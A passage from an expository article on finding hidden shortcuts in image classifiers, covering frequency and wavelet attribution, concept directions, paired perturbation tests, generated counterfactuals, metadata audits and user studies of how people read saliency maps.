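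The third example from Vielhaben and colleagues is a network that classifies heartbeats, in which nobody had planted a cue. In 44.3 per cent of the test recordings, the highest relevance was at frequency zero, the average of the recording. They conclude that the network relied on this average instead of the features cardiologists use. However, the method favours large amplitudes, much as gradient times input favours bright pixels, and the average is the largest amplitude in any signal that stays well above zero. A more direct test would be to add a small constant to the recordings and check whether the predictions change.

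Perturbation methods can also work on frequencies. FreqRISE hides random frequencies instead of random pixels, but *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026) notes that the method needs many samples and often produces noisy maps.

A Fourier wave extends across the whole image, so its score shows how fine the relevant detail is but not where it lies. Wavelets are short wave patterns that each cover a limited area. A wavelet transform splits an image into a smaller, coarser version and three sets of details (horizontal, vertical and diagonal), then repeatedly splits the coarse version in the same way. In *One Wave To Explain Them All*, Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2024) calculate gradients for the wavelet coefficients by passing them through the inverse transform. They also adapt SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients to wavelets.

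They tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs by adding or deleting features in order of attribution and tracking the probability of the class. The wavelet version of Integrated Gradients scored 0.447 for adding (higher is better) and 0.049 for deleting (lower is better). Grad-CAM scored 0.364 and 0.303. The comparison may favour wavelets, because the features appear to be coefficients for the wavelet method and pixels for Grad-CAM, and a few coarse coefficients contain most of a recognisable picture. Vielhaben and colleagues warn that such tests can't compare coordinate systems accurately, because deletion has different side effects in each.

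Another result from Kasmi and colleagues is more useful for faint cues. They added up the attribution at each scale and found that an ordinary ResNet relied more on fine detail than networks trained to resist small, deliberately chosen disturbances. A developer could use the same sum to check whether a network depends heavily on fine detail, without suspecting any particular cue. But fine detail includes hair and fabric as well as sensor noise, so the sum can't identify a shortcut by itself.

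### An inspection system that counted grain

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, combined frequency attribution with a change to the images. They studied a simple detector of manufacturing defects, which stores photographs of flawless products and measures how far a new photograph x is from the most similar ones:

score = soft minimum over j of Σᵢ (xᵢ − uⱼᵢ)²

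Here uⱼ is a stored photograph, and the soft minimum is an average dominated by the smallest distances. For bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood, the detector reached F1 scores above 0.9. (F1 combines the share of defects that the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.)

The pixel maps mostly highlighted the defects, but a noticeable part of the score came from the background. The researchers added a cosine transform and its inverse in front of the detector and split the score jointly across pixels and frequencies. The background's contribution came mostly from high frequencies.

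Suppose an inspection system rejects a product when the squared distance between its photograph and a stored one exceeds a threshold. Both photographs have 224×224 pixels and independent grain with a standard deviation of 2 grey levels. The grain adds 2 × 2² × 50,176, or about 401,000, to the squared distance. A scratch that changes 400 pixels by 30 grey levels adds another 360,000. A threshold of about 581,000, halfway between the totals with and without the scratch, separates scratched products from flawless ones. If better software later removes the grain from new photographs, a scratched product scores about 561,000 and passes inspection, although the scratch is as visible as before.

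Kauffmann and colleagues tested whether the real detector had this weakness. They had first shrunk the photographs with nearest-neighbour resizing, which keeps one original pixel for each new one and discards the rest. They then shrank the test photographs with a smoothing method instead, which preserves image quality better. The share of defects the detector missed rose from 4 to 26 per cent. The table shows the F1 scores, including those of PatchCore, a more advanced detector that compares features from a trained network.

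| Detector | Original resizing | Smoother resizing |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Absolute distance | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Fourth power of distance | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Squared distance, blurred input | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore, blurred input | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Absolute distance did worst with the new resizing because it gives many small differences more weight relative to a few large ones. Blurring the input nearly eliminated the effect of the resizing change on both detectors and slightly improved the original scores, so the detectors hadn't needed the finest detail.

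Some of the loss may come from the threshold, because smoother resizing lowered the scores of all photographs. In the invented example, a lower threshold would solve the problem, since flawless products now score about 201,000. But a factory would have to know the photographs had changed before it could adjust the threshold.

The pixel map alone would probably have reassured an inspector, because most of the colour was on the defect. The frequency analysis showed that the rest came from fine detail, and nobody had to suspect the resizing software first. The researchers still needed the resizing test to measure how many defects the detector would miss. This was a favourable case, because a squared distance can be split exactly into contributions from each pixel or frequency, while a deep network is harder to break down.

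### Directions in a network's features

A trace with no fixed place in the image may still have a consistent effect on the network's internal features. Concept activation looks for such an effect, although it did poorly on planted blur. If h is the direction it learns from example images of an artifact, the projection

s(x) = h · a(x)

measures how strongly the artifact is present in image x, where a(x) are the features. If the software keeps only the highest value of each feature across the image, the position of the artifact no longer matters.

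Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, applied this approach to brightness, which varies between scanners. They brightened 10 per cent of the chest X-rays of patients with an enlarged heart and trained three networks to detect the condition. When they brightened all the test X-rays, accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.52 for a VGG16, from 0.81 to 0.42 for a ResNet-50 and from 0.80 to 0.25 for a vision transformer. The transformer wrongly detected an enlarged heart in 97 per cent of the X-rays of patients without one, up from 12 per cent.

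A version of SpRAy revealed the VGG16's brightness shortcut. Clustering heatmaps works best when the artifact is always in the same place, so this version clustered the relevance scores of the model's internal features instead. The brightened X-rays formed a clear group of outliers. Clustering the features themselves to find outliers did not reveal the brightness cue.

The researchers already knew which X-rays they had brightened. Someone who didn't would have to notice that the X-rays in the group were brighter than the others. That seems feasible for brightness, but a group of images that share a sensor-noise pattern would look like any other group.

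The search also relies on the artifact being unusual. When Pahde and colleagues planted noise in half of the heart recordings in one class, those recordings formed a cluster but didn't stand out as outliers. In many datasets of AI-generated images, every generated image is lossless, so the format cue would be normal for the class and might not stand out either.

Clustering a network's features on photographs of skin lesions showed that the network used a bluish tint to recognise melanoma. Nobody had planted this cue. A tint can come from the camera or from the lesion itself, so an expert has to decide whether it is a shortcut.

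Once researchers have a direction for an artifact, they can also remove it from the features:

a′ = a − λh

where λ controls how much to subtract. Doing this only for images that meet a condition, such as appearing to contain the artifact, raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on brightened X-rays from 0.42 to 0.76, while its accuracy on normal X-rays stayed at 0.81. This is good evidence that the network used brightness.

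The direction depends on the examples used to find it. If all the bright X-rays come from one hospital, the direction may represent the hospital instead of the brightness. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that directions from linear classifiers often separate the examples accurately while relying heavily on features that merely correlate with the concept. *SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, 2026) needs only a few expert-labelled examples, but an expert still has to know which artifact to label.

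Some newer methods let software propose the concepts. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) examined features of a network that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. AI agents looked at X-rays that strongly activated a feature, with the relevant patches highlighted, and rated from 0 to 10 how likely the feature was to be a shortcut. Their instructions listed possible shortcuts such as tubes, wires, image borders and burned-in text. This removes much of the manual work, but a patch that activates a noise-sensitive feature may look like ordinary lung to the agents, just as it may to a person reading a heatmap.

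*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) avoids human inspection by tracing which internal concepts a vision transformer uses for a class. It counts a concept as spurious if the model relies on it even though it rarely occurs with the class in an unbiased environment. That frequency is hard to judge for cues people cannot see. Hardly anyone knows how often hummingbirds should appear with a particular JPEG setting, though people have some idea of how often they appear with flowers.

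### Two versions of the same image

In a paired test, a developer changes one suspected cue in an image, keeps everything else as constant as possible, and compares the model's outputs. Comparing each image with its altered version makes small effects much easier to detect. Suppose logits vary between images with a standard deviation of 3, and recompressing an image lowers its logit by 0.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the developer compares two unrelated groups of 100 images, the standard error of the difference is about 0.42, which is larger than the effect, whereas with 100 pairs it is 0.05, small enough to detect it.

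A compression test should include both photographs and generated images, because compression can add a cue and destroy evidence at the same time. For example, compressing lossless photographs might lower an AI-image detector's logit for "generated" by 1.5, while compressing lossless generated images lowers it by 4. The photographs contain no generator traces, so the drop of 1.5 must come from the detector's response to compression itself. If that response is the same for generated images, the remaining 2.5 comes from damage to the generator's traces.

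Ideally, both classes start as files that have never had lossy compression, since a developer can add JPEG traces but cannot reliably remove them. If only JPEGs are available, giving both classes the same final encoding reduces the difference between them but may leave traces of earlier compression. The unchanged versions should go through the same software as the changed ones, with lossless settings. Otherwise the software may leave a trace in only one version, which is how the first repair of the marketplace detector created a new shortcut.

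A developer can also test for one particular JPEG trace, the 8×8 grid, if the network receives the image without resizing. Cutting 8 pixels off the left side keeps the grid aligned with the network's input, whereas cutting off 4 shifts it by half a block. Either cut changes the picture's content very little. The network may react differently to the two cuts for other reasons, so the developer should repeat them on a version of the image that was never compressed. If the outputs for the two cuts differ much more with the compressed version, the network probably responds to the grid.

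Resizing and compression need separate tests because many real files have gone through both. A developer can make four versions of each image (unchanged, resized, compressed, and both) and see whether either change matters alone or only in combination. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical as the number of processing steps grows. Ten optional steps give 1,024 combinations, even before varying their order or strength.

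Filters can test for more cues because a developer doesn't have to name each one. Blurring an image weakens sensor noise, compression grain and many watermarks at once, so it could reveal that a network relies on fine detail even if nobody had thought of sensor noise. Blurring also removes legitimate detail, such as a hairline fracture, so a drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the network used a shortcut.

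A negative result covers only the changes the developer tested. A detector whose output stays the same after JPEG compression and resizing could still depend on a watermark that survives both.

### Generated counterparts

Some cues, such as a chest drain, are hard to add or remove with ordinary image processing. A generative model can instead produce a counterfactual image, which shows how the picture would have to change for the classifier to give a different answer.

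In *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-Based Radiologic Image Interpretation Using Generative Pretraining*, Han, Žigutytė and colleagues (2023) built DiffChest, a system that generates counterfactual chest X-rays. They trained it on 515,704 X-rays of 194,956 patients. An encoder converts an X-ray into 512 numbers, and a simple classifier uses these numbers to diagnose diseases. To make a counterfactual, the software shifts the numbers to make a chosen diagnosis more likely, and a diffusion model turns the result back into an X-ray.

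A radiologist found that some of the generated X-rays showed not only the disease but also drainage tubes, catheters and wires that doctors use to treat or monitor patients. Three radiologists then checked real X-rays for the same objects, using 30 X-rays for each of three conditions. They found at least one object in 82.2 per cent of the X-rays labelled with heart insufficiency, 42.2 per cent of those labelled with fluid around the lungs, and 16.7 per cent of those labelled with a collapsed lung.

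The software didn't need a list of these objects, which is a clear advantage over a paired test. But the results don't show how much each object affects the diagnosis. The generator may add a tube along with signs of disease because the two often occur together in its training data, even if the classifier gives the tube little weight. An edit that adds only the tube would test this.

The method is poorly suited to cues that people can't see. The radiologists identified only visible objects, and they would have missed a faint change in sensor noise. Subtracting the original from the counterfactual and brightening the difference might not help, because a generator changes pixels throughout an image even when it only reconstructs it. A developer could average the frequencies of many such differences and compare them with those of plain reconstructions, but this would work only if the generator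 can reproduce the cue.

### Audits of file records

Metadata can reveal a possible shortcut before anyone trains the image network. A developer lists what is known about each file (format, dimensions, compression tables, camera, date, source) and checks whether any entry predicts the label, for example by training a small classifier on the metadata alone. If the classifier predicts the label on new files better than chance, the image network may have access to a shortcut.

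*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that models tend to learn a shortcut when it is less noisy than the relevant features. An entry that predicts the label almost perfectly is therefore worth checking first, especially if the intended task is hard.

If a network already exists, the developer can also compare its accuracy across groups of images defined by their metadata, such as their source. Kauffmann and colleagues give the example of a COVID-19 classifier for chest X-rays. Most of the healthy examples came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), while all the COVID-19 cases came from a mixed collection on GitHub. The classifier's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on patients with and without COVID-19, was 88.6 per cent overall but only 75.2 per cent on the GitHub images.

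The classifier was right about all 45 NIH images in the test set but gave false positives for 10 (40 per cent) of the 25 GitHub images without COVID-19. With so few images, the exact percentage is uncertain, but the difference from the NIH images is large enough to matter. The comparison doesn't show which feature of the GitHub images caused the errors. The researchers also mapped which parts of the X-rays made the underlying encoder treat pairs of them as similar, and these maps highlighted text printed on the images.

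Metadata audits depend on what people recorded and kept. Websites often strip metadata from uploaded pictures, and converting a JPEG to PNG removes the JPEG header but leaves compression traces in the pixels. An audit of the converted files could list every image as a PNG and miss a perfect association between compression and class. Finding an association in the records doesn't prove that a network uses it, so the developer still needs a paired test or a comparison of matched groups.

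### Cues nobody has thought of

Suppose a hospital updates the noise-reduction software on its X-ray machine, and most of the pneumonia cases in its dataset date from before the update, when the images were grainier. A network trained on this dataset learns to associate grain with pneumonia, but nobody who works on the network knows about the update.

A metadata audit has a good chance of finding this cue if the files still have their dates. The developer would see that date predicts diagnosis and could ask the radiology department what changed. Frequency attribution could also give the developer a clue without any records, if the network's use of fine detail differs clearly from what a normal pneumonia network needs. Clustering the internal features might separate X-rays from before and after the update, but the developer would have to work out what the X-rays in each group have in common.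 A concept direction for grain would need labelled examples, which nobody would think to collect.

A paired test that recompresses the files might change the grain enough to affect the output, and blurring them almost certainly would. The developer could still mistake the result for normal sensitivity to image quality. A counterfactual X-ray might contain slightly more grain, but a radiologist would have little reason to notice it among changes in the lungs.

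The cue would be even harder to find if the files had lost their dates and the update had left only an irregular pattern that looked like noise at every frequency. Testing the network on X-rays from another hospital might then be the only way to notice a problem. If that hospital's machine doesn't produce the pattern, accuracy should fall, but the developer couldn't tell from the fall alone whether the cause was the software, the patients or the way staff position them.

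## What people conclude from the maps

Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps themselves and also asked 200 people to judge networks with the help of explanations. About half had trained a machine-learning model, and 51 described themselves as researchers or practitioners in the field.

Participants assessed networks that recognise dog breeds, some of them normal and others reliant on a planted artifact. Alongside the predictions, participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV concept scores, the most influential training images, or no explanation. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group that the networks might rely on spurious cues. Everyone then rated how likely they were to recommend the network for use, from 1 ("Definitely Not") to 5 ("Definitely"). The table gives the median ratings. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference, apparently from the participants who got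 no explanation.

| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Faulty network, no warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad map | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Training images | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who received a warning and saw concept scores conclusively rejected the faulty network. If the artifact was among the concepts shown, they could read its name next to a high score, whereas participants who saw a heatmap had to work out what the colour meant.

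The table supports the maps slightly more than the paper's conclusion does. Among people without a warning, the faulty network's median rating was 4 with no explanation and 3 with a map, while the normal network's was 4 either way. So the maps may have made people hesitate about the faulty network. But a one-point difference may not mean much, since participants who had a warning and no explanation gave the faulty network a 4 and the normal one a 3 with only the predictions to go by.

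A rating like this also depends on whether people mind a shortcut they have noticed. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) reports that pilot participants judged a network fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Some of the people who chose 3 may have spotted the artifact and considered it harmless.

The study also provides little evidence about invisible cues, because the paper doesn't state which artifact the faulty network relied on. The full-page example maps at the end of its appendix include networks that relied on the tag or the stripes but none that relied on blur, and the paper doesn't say whether participants saw these maps. The paper also limits its one success, with concept scores, to visible artifacts. All the participants who failed to reject the faulty network may therefore have been looking at maps of something they could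 see.

### Judging a network by its answers

An earlier experiment suggests why people approve faulty networks. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80 per cent of them had some experience with machine learning. Participants saw each network's predictions together with attribution maps made with the gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients.

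According to Adebayo's doctoral thesis, one of the networks was trained on pictures in which every breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees. Its accuracy was 99.1 per cent on test pictures with the same backgrounds, while the normal network reached 91.0 per cent on ordinary pictures. Other networks, which had scrambled weights or were trained on random labels, were right only about one time in ten.

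Participants recommended the normal network and rejected the scrambled ones, mostly because of the breed names. Their ratings of the background network varied widely. This makes sense if people judge a network by its answers, because a shortcut produces correct answers as long as the test pictures contain it. The experiment had no group without maps, so it doesn't show whether the maps changed anyone's mind. According to the thesis, Chu and others found in 2020 that people couldn't use maps effectively to find a spurious cue in a network that estimates age.

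### Predicting what a network will do

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, measured whether maps helped people predict a network's answers, instead of collecting ratings. They recruited 1,150 people online. Each participant studied five pictures with the network's answers and, in most groups, with maps. The participant then predicted the network's answers for seven new pictures without maps, and repeated this twice with other pictures. A control group saw maps of eye-catching areas, made without using the network.

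There were three tasks. In the first, a network told wolves from huskies by the background. In the second, a network distinguished two families of leaves that people can't tell apart by shape. In the third, a standard ImageNet network often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table gives each group's accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who saw no maps, so 1 means the maps made no difference.

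| Map | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye-catching areas (no model) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Maps clearly helped with the wolves and huskies. Grad-CAM raised average accuracy from about 62 to 82 per cent, which is good evidence that a map can help people learn about a shortcut they can see. The gain was smaller for the leaves, and no method helped with the foxes.

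Colin and colleagues found that deletion tests could not predict these differences. In the two tasks where maps helped, some of the methods with the best deletion scores were the least useful to people.

The researchers' explanation is that a map shows people where to look but not what to look for. Someone who learns that a network uses a fox's ears still doesn't know whether it responds to their length, outline or colour. To test this, the researchers measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The more similar the regions were, the less the maps helped, and the foxes' regions looked very similar with every method.

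This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only three tasks, which also differed in their networks and in how much people already knew about the subject. If it is right, high-quality JPEG compression would be an extreme case, because the highlighted regions would be nearly identical.

### Sorted pictures as an alternative

A developer can also learn about a network just by looking at many pictures and the network's outputs for them. Sixt and colleagues compared this with two kinds of explanation. They generated pictures of two invented animal species made of blocks, which differ in leg position. Colour and block shape were also related to the species, while background and posture were not.

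The researchers then changed one attribute at a time to find out what their network had learned. Changing the legs flipped its answer in 41.7 per cent of cases, changing the colour in 7.1 per cent and changing the block shape in 3.9 per cent. Changing the background flipped it in 2.6 per cent, but in no consistent direction.

Participants judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network. One group saw 50 pictures sorted into columns by the network's logit. A second saw counterfactual pictures, in which an animal gradually changed as the logit rose or fell. The third saw example pictures with highlighted regions that corresponded to concepts software had found in the network's features.

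People answered correctly 80.8 per cent of the time with the sorted pictures and 84.5 per cent with the counterfactuals, which was not a significant difference overall. The counterfactuals did help people recognise the role of colour, which 82.3 per cent got right, compared with 59.2 per cent with the sorted pictures. Many people who missed the role of colour had expected every picture to fit the rule.

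Participants shown the highlighted concepts answered correctly only 32.2 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. These displays weren't attribution maps, but they posed a similar problem for the viewer. One participant noticed that the highlighting covered the animal but not the background, and concluded that "it could be because of color, shape or rotation". All three occupy the same pixels, so highlighting could not show which one mattered.

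### Trust in explanations and advice

Another worry is that people trust a network more just because it comes with an explanation. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a position paper, cites experiments in which people treated explanations as a general sign of competence without judging their content. In the dog-breed ratings, however, people who had no warning were less willing to recommend the faulty network when they saw an explanation.

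Results may depend on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) looked for automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's advice even when it is wrong. It counts nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't, though its list of the nine names one study twice. Five of the nine studies paid online workers to do tasks they had no stake in, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of the bias or none.

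Expertise does not reliably protect people from wrong AI suggestions. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and others in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. The suggestions were deliberately wrong in 12 of the 40 cases. When the suggestion was wrong, the rate of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The experiment tested the effect of advice, so it doesn't show whether a heatmap would have made the radiologists more or less critical.

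Radiologists' expectations of heatmaps could be a problem when the cue is invisible. In the survey *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), radiologists defined explainability as a model's ability to focus on clinically relevant features and to provide explanations in several forms, including heatmaps. Senior radiologists were particularly concerned about bias in the training data. But a network that detects scanner grain in the lungs could seem to meet the surveyed radiologists' definition, because its map would cover the lungs.

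### A correct highlight on an ordinary patch

The pneumonia network discussed earlier relies on grain from before a software update. A correct map of one X-ray might colour the lower left lung, where the grain is strongest. A radiologist may find a slight haze there and conclude that the network responded to it. If the lung looks healthy, the radiologist may decide that the network is oversensitive to normal lung markings. Both explanations are medically sensible, and neither would lead anyone to ask about the software.

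When a map highlights a hospital tag or the snow behind a husky, viewers can't easily assume that the model is using a relevant feature, as they might when the cue is grain or compression. People's success with visible cues may therefore not carry over to cues they can't see.

None of these studies tested the problem directly by giving people correct maps of a cue that they couldn't see. Sixt and colleagues came closest, by accident. Their counterfactual pictures were supposed to change only what mattered to the network, but the background colour also shifted very slightly. A separate network measured the average shift as 0.045, compared with 0.440 for the animal's colour.

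Of the 62 participants who saw these pictures, 29 wrote that the background didn't change, and 21 noticed that it did. Twelve of those 21 thought the background was relevant, and the other nine considered the change too subtle to matter. The nine were right, since the network didn't use the background consistently. But the same reasoning would lead someone to dismiss a faint compression trace that determined the network's answer.

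A direct test would be fairly simple to set up. Researchers could train a network whose answers depend only on compression, confirm this by recompressing the pictures, and work out which regions contribute most. Some participants would see correct maps, some random maps, and some no maps. Asking them to predict the network's answers, as Colin and colleagues did, wouldn't be enough, because if compression is unrelated to what the pictures show, nobody can beat chance by looking at them, with or without a map.

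The researchers would also have to ask participants what they think the network relies on and how sure they are. If people who saw correct maps named hair or skin more confidently than people who saw no maps, then even correct maps would have done harm. Warning some participants about compression beforehand would show whether that makes them doubt the obvious explanation.
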